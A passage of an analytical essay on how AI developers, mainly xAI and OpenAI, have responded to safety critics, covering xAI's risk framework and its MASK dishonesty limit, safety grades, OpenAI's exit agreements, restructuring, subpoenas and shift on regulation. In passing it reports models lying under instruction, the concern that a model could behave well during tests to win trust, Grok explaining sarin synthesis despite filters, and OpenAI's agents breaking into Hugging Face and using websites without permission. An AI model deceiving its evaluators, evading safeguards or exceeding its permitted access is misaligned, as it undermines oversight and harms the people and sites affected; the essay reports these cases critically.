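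Anthropic, the target in this episode, did not visibly harden. Amodei became more conciliatory while still defending the company's support for regulation. Smaller groups had more reason to worry. That week, OpenAI's subpoenas to several of its critics were also in the news, and many of the nonprofit leaders Zeff contacted would speak only anonymously because they feared retaliation.

### The release of Grok 4

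Three months before Sacks's post, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic criticised Elon Musk's xAI. More than a year earlier, in May 2024, xAI had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, promising to disclose its models' capabilities and be transparent about its risk assessments. Sixteen companies agreed at the summit to publish protocols for testing their models for severe risks and reducing those risks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

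xAI (2025) produced a draft of its protocol on 10 February 2025. The draft covered only future models "not currently in development", and xAI promised an updated version within three months. It missed that deadline. The Midas Project, the watchdog that Tyler Johnston founded, pointed this out, as Çelebi reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (2025). According to *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, the watchdog also complained that xAI had not explained how it would identify and carry out measures to reduce risks, although it had agreed in Seoul to do so.

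In July an earlier version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised. It also released a new model, Grok 4, without a system card, the report in which developers usually describe a model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards.

Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote that he had not wanted to comment because he worked for a competitor, but that "it's not about competition". Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*, quotes him calling xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Barak complained that xAI had published no system card and no results of tests for dangerous capabilities. He added that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons and suicide methods, and that its "companion mode" amplified people's emotional dependence on chatbots. To show that xAI was out of line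 with other developers, he named four that publish such reports: DeepSeek in China and three of OpenAI's US competitors.

Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the release "reckless". He conceded that Google and OpenAI had problems of their own. Both had released models before publishing their system cards, but Marks said they at least tested their models before release and documented the findings.

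Both men worked for competitors, but their main complaint was easy to check. Their doubts about whether xAI had done any safety testing were harder to verify, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, disputed them. He said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI did not respond when asked whether a system card existed.

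### What xAI published in August

On 20 August 2025, about five weeks after the criticism, xAI (2025) issued a finished risk framework. It also published its first model card (also called a system card).

xAI set one numerical limit for the risk of losing control of an AI system. It would release a model only if the model's "dishonesty rate" was less than 1 in 2 on a test called MASK. In this test, researchers ask a model a question in a neutral setting, then ask it again with an instruction that gives it a reason to lie. For example, they tell the model to act as a marketing assistant for a zoo, then have a potential visitor ask whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model's reply contradicts its answer in the neutral setting, they count it as a lie.

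The limit is even weaker than it sounds, because a model can also evade a question without lying. An earlier model, Grok 2, lied in 63% of cases, answered honestly in 14%, and evaded the question or gave no clear answer in the other 23%. A model that lied in 49% of cases and evaded the question in 40% would pass, although it was honest in only 11%.

These figures for Grok 2 come from *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on AI Lab Watch, a site run by Zach Stein-Perlman that tracks developers' safety practices. The post's main objection is that MASK measures the wrong thing. A model that lies about mammoths because someone told it to promote a zoo is following instructions, whereas the worry about losing control is that a model might pursue its own aims and behave well during tests to gain people's trust. Such a model could get a perfect score on MASK. According to the post, probably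 no existing test could provide strong evidence against this danger.

xAI also set a numerical limit on misuse, saying its models would answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The company judged Grok 4 to be strong in these subjects, so safety depended on the filters and instructions meant to make it refuse. AI Lab Watch's critic found that Grok 4 would still explain how to make the nerve agent sarin after xAI had announced these safeguards. By the time the critic's post appeared, Grok refused. Further tests suggested that xAI was now blocking certain words and that the model sometimes recognised a harmful request. The critic presumed that a persistent user could still get around these measures.

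xAI also changed the model card without saying so. The first version reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had evaluated Grok 4. It had found that without safeguards the model could plausibly help a non-expert create a chemical or biological weapon, as other leading models could. xAI removed every mention of the institute within two days but left the date on the card unchanged. The card still cited unnamed "third-party testing" as evidence that Grok 4 was worse at hacking than a human professional.

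The deletion looks like concealment, but it may have an innocent explanation, such as the institute having asked xAI not to name it. AI Lab Watch's critic didn't know the reason. The post criticising the framework came out after the deletion, so the post can't have caused it.

xAI's new documents therefore gave outsiders more to examine, but bound xAI to very little. A week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, whose model card reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, well above the limit xAI had just set. xAI argued that this was not a serious concern because it didn't expect people to use the model as a general assistant. The limit, as written, made no exception for coding models.

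### Why xAI published anything

The competitors' criticism preceded the publications by only a few weeks, but xAI had several other reasons to act that summer. It had signed the Seoul commitments and was three months late with its own framework. The European Union's duties for companies offering general-purpose AI models had begun to apply on 2 August. The "MechaHitler" affair had embarrassed xAI worldwide, and within days the company had apologised and changed Grok's instructions.

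Other critics wanted the same documents. In July the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organised the 2023 pause letter, graded developers on safety in its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025). It advised xAI to publish its tests in future model cards and bring its draft framework up to the standard of Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Even if Barak and Marks had said nothing, xAI would have faced this advice and the Midas Project's complaint about the missed deadline.

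The criticism probably affected the model card more than the framework. xAI had already promised the framework and would probably have published it eventually. But xAI's February draft said only that the company might share test results with "relevant audiences", and it had released earlier versions of Grok without a card. Barak and Marks complained most about the missing card. However, nobody at xAI has publicly cited their posts as a reason, and no internal documents have come out.

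xAI can't have set its lenient limit on lying out of contempt for Barak and Marks, so the limit doesn't show that their criticism hardened the company. The February draft already gave "<50%" as an example, five months before they wrote anything.

Some of xAI's other commitments did weaken between February and August. In the draft, the company said it "would immediately notify" law enforcement if it learned of an imminent threat of serious harm, and would temporarily shut down a system that made a catastrophe materially more likely. In August it wrote that it "may" do these things. This could mean the company had become less willing to act, but lawyers also tend to remove firm promises from a document before it takes effect.

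### xAI since 2025

xAI has continued to revise the framework, and each revision has brought it closer to the wording of a law. On 30 December 2025, two days before California's SB 53 took effect, xAI (2025) issued a version that it said complied with the law. The limit on lying was the same, word for word. The newest version took effect on 30 June 2026. In it, xAI (2026) uses the terms of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and promises a full risk assessment of its most advanced models at least once a year.

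| | February 2025 (draft) | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Future models only | Grok and other models | Grok and other models | Grok and other frontier models |
| Limit on lying in MASK | Under 50%, as an example | Under 1 in 2 | Under 1 in 2 | No number |
| Limit on answers to restricted biology and chemistry questions | No number | Under 1 in 20 | Under 1 in 20 | No number |
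| Limits for tests of dangerous knowledge and skills | Examples for six tests | No numbers | No numbers | No numbers |

The June framework is more thorough in some ways. It adds manipulation as a major risk, and it lists employees and state-sponsored hackers among those who might steal xAI's models. In August 2025 the company had claimed to be secure only against thieves who did not work for a state, and Musk said the following week that an engineer had taken its entire code. But the new framework has no numbers, so outsiders can no longer catch xAI exceeding a limit, as they could with Grok Code Fast 1. xAI now says only that it will release a model if it judges the risks "acceptable".

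Andrew Critch's argument predicts this kind of retreat, since critics had used xAI's own numbers to embarrass the company. But there is no evidence that the criticism caused the retreat. xAI may have rewritten the document to satisfy European regulators, although it could have adopted their terms and still kept its numbers.

xAI has also kept publishing model cards. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, the company reports that it still tests for lying with a modified version of MASK. The card also explains how xAI discourages bad behaviour during training. Another AI model judges how severe the behaviour is, and the training process then reduces the reward that Grok receives for it.

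Critics of xAI now also appeal to investors, because Musk's rocket company SpaceX has acquired it. WIRED reported that, as SpaceX prepared to sell shares to the public, several safety groups argued in a letter that xAI's poor safety record could complicate how investors saw the combined company. Two of the people behind the letter, Steven Adler and Page Hedley, used to work at OpenAI. They still know from the inside how a developer works, but because they have left, Sacks's charge is harder to make against them than against Barak.

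xAI has changed its disclosure practices, and the change has lasted. It used to release models without safety reports and now publishes them. On the more important question of what it does to make its models safe, most of its response looks like cosmetic compliance. It set a limit that hardly restricted it, exceeded the limit within a week, and later removed it. The extra safeguards against requests such as the one about sarin are a small exception. The evidence does not show hardening, because xAI's weak safety practices predate the criticism.

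### The AI Safety Index

xAI received a failing grade in the most recent ratings, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Each company's overall score is the average of its six area scores, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0 and an F can be worth 0.

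| Company | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

xAI had received a D in the previous edition, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. They also saw nothing in xAI's framework that connected exceeding a limit to a decision about releasing a model, which made the limits "effectively non-binding". They gave the company an F for current harms, citing reports that people had used Grok to create sexual images of children and to undress people, including minors, in photographs.

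Changes in the index may explain part of the fall. The institute added indicators for safety incidents and military work to the area of current harms, and one reviewer was new. The reviewers finished too early to consider xAI's June framework. They also depend on what companies disclose, so they can't always tell whether a company has done little or just hasn't disclosed what it did.

For the first time, xAI did not answer the institute's survey, even though answering is one of the 37 indicators and companies lose marks if they don't. It may have lost patience with its critics, or the staff who used to fill in the survey may have left or been busy.

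xAI could also question the neutrality of the panel. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a group that signed the letter about xAI's safety record. But the other reviewers include Stuart Russell and several academics, and each final grade is an average.

### Whether ratings change what developers do

Like the audit of facial-recognition companies, the index names several competitors at once. The audit measured error rates that a company could reproduce and reduce, but the index's experts each choose how to weight the indicators, so a company can't tell how much a particular improvement would raise its grade.

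The institute gives each company specific advice, so readers can check whether the company followed it. In 2025 it told Google DeepMind to publish its full whistleblowing policy, the rules for employees who report wrongdoing, as OpenAI had done. A year later, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published theirs in full, while DeepMind had disclosed some details or related policies.

xAI did follow the advice to publish tests in its model cards, at least in form. The Grok 4 card appeared a month after the 2025 index. The timing fits, but Barak and Marks were making the same demand in the same month, so nobody can separate the index's effect from theirs.

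Meta is the company most likely to have improved under this kind of pressure. It rose from sixth to fourth in the Future of Life Institute's ranking after publishing a more detailed framework and running more tests. However, xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also updated their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. In its main findings, the institute does not attribute any of these changes to its grades.

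The leading companies have also gone back on promises despite good grades. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous, in some cases because competitors might not do the same. Anthropic still ranked first. A company that cares only about its rank can lower its standards without losing its place, as long as its competitors lower theirs too.

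There is no well-documented case of a developer changing a safety practice because of its grade. The grades may still affect third parties. A legislator who wants to know whether voluntary promises are enough can see from the index that no company scored above a C+.

### The quarrel between Altman and Amodei

In February 2026 Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials that mocked chatbots for slipping advertisements into their advice. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied on X that the commercials were funny but dishonest, because OpenAI would never run advertisements in that way, and complained that Anthropic sold an expensive product to rich people. OpenAI had already announced in January that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, so the commercials did not cause the plan. They did not stop it either, as the test began a few days after this exchange.

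The next dispute was about military work. Anthropic, concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost its contract, according to the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI then made its own agreement with the Pentagon. In a message to Anthropic's staff that leaked in early March, Dario Amodei accused OpenAI of misleading people about the safeguards in that agreement. He later apologised for the message's tone.

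OpenAI did change its policy during this dispute, adding wording to the agreement against deliberate surveillance of Americans, and Altman admitted that the company had rushed the announcement. Amodei's accusations probably didn't contribute to the change, because Altman announced it before Amodei's message leaked, and many of OpenAI's users and employees had also objected to the deal. Anthropic's refusal may have contributed by showing that a developer could turn the Pentagon down.

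The insults may have made the two men like each other less, which would matter if it raised the enmity between their companies, as the racing model defines it. But the insults did not stop the companies from taking similar positions. Later in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, within days of each other, endorsed having the option to slow or pause development of the most advanced AI if their competitors did the same. In September, Altman publicly agreed with Amodei's call to pace that development.

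## How OpenAI has answered its critics

OpenAI has faced public criticism since the week it launched, over how much it publishes, how it treats its staff, who controls it and which laws it supports. It conceded on some of these issues and resisted on others, so the two responses can be compared. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI was a small nonprofit laboratory in 2015 and is now a huge business preparing to sell shares to the public.

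### How much to share

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, its co-founder Sam Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone". Within a week, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander objected to this promise in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex.

Alexander imagined a race between two teams. Dr Good keeps testing his AI until he is confident that people can control it, while Dr Amoral wants only to finish first. Dr Amoral would win a fair race because he skips the tests. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would all join Dr Good and give him a lead. But if Dr Good publishes what he learns, Dr Amoral can download it and the lead disappears.

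The argument depends on the assumptions that AI might become superhuman too quickly for anyone to react (a hard takeoff) and that a powerful AI would be hard to control. If progress is slow and control is easy, openness is useful because it stops one company from holding all the power. Alexander thought the founders were guarding against the smaller danger. But he insulted nobody, and he hoped the founders were smarter than he was and knew something he didn't.

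On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, a competitor of OpenAI, emailed Musk a link to the essay, along with congratulations on a rocket landing and a warning that open-sourcing AI might be very dangerous. OpenAI blacked out the sender's name when it published the emails in 2024, but his name appears in a trial exhibit reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026). Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders, and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, answered 48 minutes later.

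Sutskever summarised the essay's argument and wrote that "it will make sense to start being less open" as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term, because it helped with recruitment. Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

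OpenAI (2024) quoted this email in a blog post answering Musk's lawsuit, but left out the bracketed words that came next. Those words appear in the full email, which sdan (2024) reproduced along with the others OpenAI had released. With them included, the email describes a plan to be open while OpenAI needed researchers and to publish less later.

Sutskever doesn't say in the email that the essay had changed his mind. He explains the company's name as if its meaning were already settled, and he justifies sharing in the meantime as a way to recruit, which has nothing to do with Alexander's argument. His colleagues had also thought about keeping control of the technology before the essay appeared. In a May 2015 message collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman told Musk that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to build AI first. In June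 he proposed that a foundation own the technology, with five people deciding how to use it whenever the right use wasn't obvious. This proposal is closer to Sutskever's email than to what Altman told Levy in December.

On the other hand, 48 minutes is long enough to read an essay and be persuaded by it, and Sutskever drew his conclusion straight after summarising Alexander's. An earlier message from him on the subject would show whether the essay changed his mind. Without one, the most likely explanation is that the essay prompted him to state a view he already held or found easy to accept.

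OpenAI did become less open, but slowly. In 2019 it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for several months. According to KTVU's *Live updates* from the Musk trial, Altman said that OpenAI publicly removed the open-source aim from its founding certificate in 2022. In 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 without explaining how it had built it, citing both competition and safety. Alexander got much of what he had asked for, though a company with such valuable secrets would probably have stopped publishing them anyway. Sutskever told The Verge in 2023 that OpenAI had been wrong to share so much. In 2016 he had privately expected it to stop.

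### The exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox on 17 May that people who refused could lose equity they had already earned, and that the agreement forbade those who signed from mentioning it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI-risk researcher, left that April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth.

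Altman answered the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity and wouldn't, that the clause should never have existed, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about it. He also said that the company had been correcting its exit papers for about a month. Vox then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave the company the power to take back equity. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing them from the promise, except where the company had made the same promise in return.

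Kokotajlo's refusal gave the story a person who had been ready to lose a fortune to speak. Piper obtained the documents, which made the practice impossible to deny. OpenAI's employees had money at stake whether or not they worried about extinction, and the company could not risk angering them that week. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led the team working on controlling superhuman AI, had just resigned, and Leike said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

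If Altman's account of the past month is right, OpenAI had started to change its exit paperwork before the article appeared. But that change would have helped only people who had not yet left, so the publicity is the best explanation for why OpenAI also released those who had already signed the old terms.

OpenAI said it had never used the clause, so the concession cost it very little money. But the company did give up a way of keeping former staff quiet, and they soon spoke out. In June thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking developers to let staff raise safety concerns without retaliation. In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo and Richard Ngo, opposed the company's restructuring plans in a brief filed in Musk's lawsuit.

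### Nonprofit control

Those plans, proposed in December 2024, would have turned OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation, which has to balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit that had controlled the business from the start would have received shares and lost control. Investors wanted a simpler structure, and SoftBank could reduce its very large investment if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025.

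The opponents had different motives. Musk was suing, and Encode, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, filed a brief on his side. In April 2025 a group of former employees and academics, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, published an open letter urging the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan, partly because a company under pressure to make profits might neglect safety. A coalition of California charities and community groups was more concerned that assets built up for the public would pass to investors.

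On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Its chairman, Bret Taylor, said the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. The attorneys general had legal authority over the charity and could have gone to court on OpenAI's behalf, which people who write open letters could not do. Both offices had begun asking questions by December 2024, so the April letter did not start their inquiries. It may have given them arguments, and it showed that some of the people who had built OpenAI's models opposed the plan. The attorneys general probably mattered most, and AI-risk researchers helped by addressing them instead of Altman.

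OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the business and could appoint and remove its directors. The attorneys general also obtained safety conditions, including a foundation committee that could halt a release. But OpenAI still turned the business into a public benefit corporation and abolished the cap on investors' profits. Nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the board of the business, so they would largely be overseeing themselves. Because the foundation kept real legal rights, this was more than cosmetic compliance, but critics who wanted an independent check on the company got much less than they had asked for.

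### Helen Toner's paper

Altman reacted very differently in 2023 to criticism from Helen Toner, an OpenAI board member who works on AI policy at Georgetown University. That October, Toner, Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper about how outsiders can tell whether a government or company means what it says about AI. It recommends looking for costly signals, which are statements or actions that would hurt whoever makes them if they proved insincere. It argues that Anthropic sent one by delaying the release of its chatbot Claude and so giving up an early lead. By contrast, it says, OpenAI's release of ChatGPT appeared to have set off frantic corner-cutting among its competitors.

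Altman told colleagues in an email that he had reprimanded Toner, the *New York Times* reported. He wrote that any criticism from a board member "carries a lot of weight", and he was worried because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. Toner defended the paper as academic analysis. She later said that Altman had lied to other directors to get her off the board. Someone familiar with Altman's view told the *New Yorker* that Altman admitted he had been clumsy in trying to remove a director, but denied manipulating the board.

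On 17 November the board fired Altman. The dispute behind the firing began before the paper. Sutskever, also a director, testified in 2026 that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year before the vote. He had spent about a year collecting evidence of what he called Altman's "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Altman returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, and Toner lost her board seat.

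If Toner's account is right, this was retaliation. Evidence that OpenAI hardened on safety is harder to find. In the month the paper came out, OpenAI announced a team to study catastrophic risks and promised a policy on them, which it published in December. OpenAI was already preparing the policy, so the paper didn't prompt it, but the policy is still evidence against the idea that the paper made OpenAI more careless.

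Toner's departure may also have hardened the board. She and Tasha McCauley, who left with her, were among the directors most concerned about AI risk, and their replacements were better known in business and government. But they left because the attempt to fire Altman failed, and OpenAI's outside lawyers later concluded that concerns about product safety had not led to the firing.

### The subpoenas

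In 2025 OpenAI used Musk's lawsuit to send subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to Encode and six other nonprofits that had criticised it. Zeff, citing NBC News, reported that OpenAI asked for communications about Musk and about Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. OpenAI also asked Encode for communications about SB 53, the California law on safety reporting, which Encode had supported.

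Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, made the matter public that October. He wrote that a sheriff's deputy had brought a subpoena to his home while he and his wife were having dinner, and he denied that Musk was funding Encode. He thought OpenAI was using the lawsuit to intimidate people who wanted it regulated.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that a group joining a lawsuit should expect a subpoena. OpenAI had found it suspicious that several organisations opposed its restructuring after Musk sued, and wanted to know "who was funding them and whether there was any coordination".

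Kwon had a point about Encode, which had filed a brief on Musk's side. Meta, another competitor, had also asked California's attorney general to block the restructuring, so OpenAI had some reason to wonder whether its opponents were working together. But this doesn't explain the request about SB 53, which had nothing to do with whether OpenAI had broken promises to Musk, or why OpenAI thought Musk was behind so much of the opposition. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Zeff that many AI safety advocates are very critical of Musk's company xAI. Steinhauser's group had not received a subpoena, but he thought OpenAI wanted to silence critics and deter other nonprofits from speaking.

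Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, also objected. He wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great", and said that he might be risking his career by saying so. A prominent figure in AI safety told Zeff that the company's researchers and its government affairs team were increasingly divided, since the researchers published reports on the dangers of AI while the lobbyists opposed SB 53. If so, critics could have provoked the lobbyists without affecting the researchers.

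The subpoenas were hostile to the critics, whatever OpenAI's reasons for sending them, but the dispute did not visibly harden its policy on regulation. OpenAI (2025) had already complained to Governor Gavin Newsom about a "patchwork of state rules" on 12 August, two months before Calvin spoke out. Its argument against SB 53 was still that it preferred uniform federal rules.

### Blaming "doomers" for violence

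In April 2026, after an attack on Altman's home, OpenAI linked the violence to the rhetoric of "doomers", a dismissive name for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. The company's fear was understandable, because someone who hears often enough that a man is about to kill their children may decide to stop him by force. Geoffrey Miller, who wanted developers' employees denounced as traitors, proposed only shame and ostracism, but someone who believed they were traitors might turn to violence.

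AI-risk researchers can answer that a warning doesn't become false or improper because a violent person agrees with it. Altman himself had given such warnings. The experiments on radical protest suggest that an attack also harms the critics' cause. Both sides therefore have a reason to prefer that critics focus on what a company does rather than call people evil. But it would be unreasonable to expect critics who believe AI might kill everyone to stop saying so.

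Altman also attacked gloomy language for commercial reasons. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* quotes him dismissing Dario Amodei's warnings about unemployment as "fear-based marketing" and adding that doomerism hadn't helped. That complaint was about a competitor and had nothing to do with violence.

OpenAI's remarks could have made it harder for AI-risk researchers to be heard, but the company did not retreat on safety policy at the time. Within two months it published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which proposed a federal safety framework based on laws several states had already passed.

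### Greg Brockman's political money

Meanwhile, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was funding a campaign against stricter laws. He and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), and pledged another $25 million for 2026. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and their firm, an investor in OpenAI, gave a total of $50 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

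The group supported candidates of both parties who wanted a single national approach to AI. It copied the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 method of running advertisements about popular subjects, such as immigration and the economy, that might not mention AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) quotes the group's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, as saying that it wanted sensible national rules "without ceding America's technological future to extreme ideological gatekeepers". AI safety advocates had a super PAC of their own, Public First, to which Anthropic pledged $20 million that February.

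Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, who designed New York's RAISE Act, a law on the safety of the most advanced models. The group spent $8 million against him in a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026, and he lost even though Public First spent $15 million to help him. OpenAI says it supported the RAISE Act, but its president helped fund the spending against Bores.

OpenAI says the Brockmans gave the money personally. Brockman has said that being in favour of AI "does not mean being anti-regulation". He told WIRED, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*, that he wanted to help politicians who supported AI although it was unpopular. Charlie Blaettler, of a group formed to oppose Leading the Future, told Reuters that industry leaders were offering "lip service to regulation" while funding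 a super PAC to defeat regulation's supporters.

The donations are stronger evidence of resistance to regulation than of hardening in response to criticism. The donors wanted to stop state laws, which OpenAI had been resisting since at least 2024. Brockman might have spent as much if every critic had been polite, because a law can cost a developer money whatever its supporters think of him. His donations were far above his previous maximum of $5,400, which he gave to Hillary Clinton's campaign in 2016, but by then AI had become a major political subject and OpenAI a much more valuable company.

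Pressure eventually had some effect on Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Some employees were uneasy about the donations he and his wife had made to Leading the Future, and an online campaign called QuitGPT urged customers to cancel their subscriptions, partly because he had also given $25 million to a group supporting President Trump. In September 2026 the *New York Times* obtained an internal message in which Brockman said that the couple had no plans to give Leading the Future any more. Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* quotes his explanation that the group had "become so much of a distraction for people here". Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who had campaigned against the group, took the decision as proof that "the pressure is working". Brockman's message suggests that the pressure worked through its effect on OpenAI's staff.

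### From opposing laws to requesting them

By then OpenAI's position on regulation had changed considerably. It had always supported some kind of federal oversight in principle, and Altman suggested to the Senate in May 2023 that the government license powerful models, but the change is clearer in its positions on particular laws.

| Date | Proposal | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | California's SB 1047, on catastrophic risks | Opposed |
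| August 2025 | State rules, including California's SB 53 | Preferred national standards and lobbied against SB 53 |
| June 2026 | A federal framework | Proposed one based on the new state laws |
| August 2026 | SB 53, by then in force | Asked California to add more rules to it |
| 9 September 2026 | Mandatory federal safety rules and four California bills | Supported |
| 15 September 2026 | Compulsory independent audits in a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act | Supported |

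In September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked Congress for mandatory testing, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and reports of serious incidents (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). He also wanted governments to agree on when developers should slow down or stop. He admitted that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the California bills, and said it had reconsidered "in light of the recent jump in capabilities". NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* adds that the company had lobbied against some of them.

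Those endorsements required little of OpenAI, because all four bills had already passed the legislature and Newsom signed two of them on the day of Lehane's post. OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act earlier in the process, when its support could still affect the result. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the company had never before supported a federal requirement for outside audits, though it backed only parts of the bill. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, also described OpenAI as the most supportive of talks between the two parties in the Senate Commerce Committee.

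Critics had demanded outside checks for years, but they are only one of several possible causes of the change in OpenAI's position. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* mentions other incidents in which agents used websites without permission, including a German site that they turned into a message board. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public and may have wanted to reassure investors. The Hugging Face attack can't have started the change, because OpenAI had published its federal blueprint in June. But the attack probably made OpenAI act faster.

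OpenAI may also have had a competitive motive. When OpenAI asked for additions to SB 53, Fortune (2026) raised the possibility that stricter rules would protect it from competitors, and critics close to the White House say the same about its federal proposals. David Sacks had made this accusation against Anthropic a year earlier. Lehane partly answers the accusation by asking Congress to regulate only the few companies with the most advanced models and to leave startups alone, but the rules could still hurt OpenAI's closest competitors more than OpenAI.

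AI-risk researchers probably influenced OpenAI most through state legislation. Encode and other advocates supported SB 53, which passed despite OpenAI's lobbying. Once California and New York had laws, the company had to obey them and stood to gain if other governments adopted the same rules. Lehane describes this strategy as "reverse federalism", in which states agree on common safeguards and Congress later adopts them. If this is what happened, critics succeeded by persuading legislators, and it made little difference whether OpenAI's executives resented them.

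OpenAI moved towards its critics on policy despite the subpoenas, the remarks about "doomers" and Brockman's donations. It opposed SB 1047 when the bill's drafters had deliberately avoided talking about extinction, and it changed its position after two more years of increasingly harsh criticism. This weighs against the argument that OpenAI would have moved sooner if its critics had been gentler.

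OpenAI's new position has done it little harm so far. On 29 September Brockman signed President Trump's voluntary safety accord for OpenAI. In November 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won seats in Congress, though many ran in safe seats. Public First won only ten of its 17 races, but the winners included Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

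The day after the election, Lehane published an essay calling for enforceable safety standards and ways to shut down dangerous AI systems. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute questioned the company's sincerity for this reason, Jolyen reported in *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election*.

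Congress may soon give OpenAI a harder choice. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a report that Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act without her Republican co-author's agreement. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, so OpenAI would still face the patchwork of state laws it complained about in 2025. It would also require developers to undergo audits and disclose what they are doing about recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to create its own successors with little human work. OpenAI says fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening today, but it is trying to build automated researchers that work under human supervision.

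## Private persuasion and appeals to all developers

A researcher who fears provoking a developer can still talk to its leader privately, or ask every developer for the same thing without accusing any of them. People have tried both approaches with the heads of the largest AI companies.

### The talks before OpenAI existed

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a closed conference in Puerto Rico for AI scientists and people who feared a catastrophe. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis both attended, and Musk soon gave the institute $10 million for safety research. Yudkowsky later said that the launch of OpenAI destroyed a "nascent spirit of cooperation", probably referring to the cooperation that began at this conference.

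Sam Altman was also listening to worried researchers. Early that year he wrote two blog posts about the danger of superhuman machines, in which he recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and called for regulation. He thanked several people for reading drafts, including Dario Amodei and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Yudkowsky's institute at the time.

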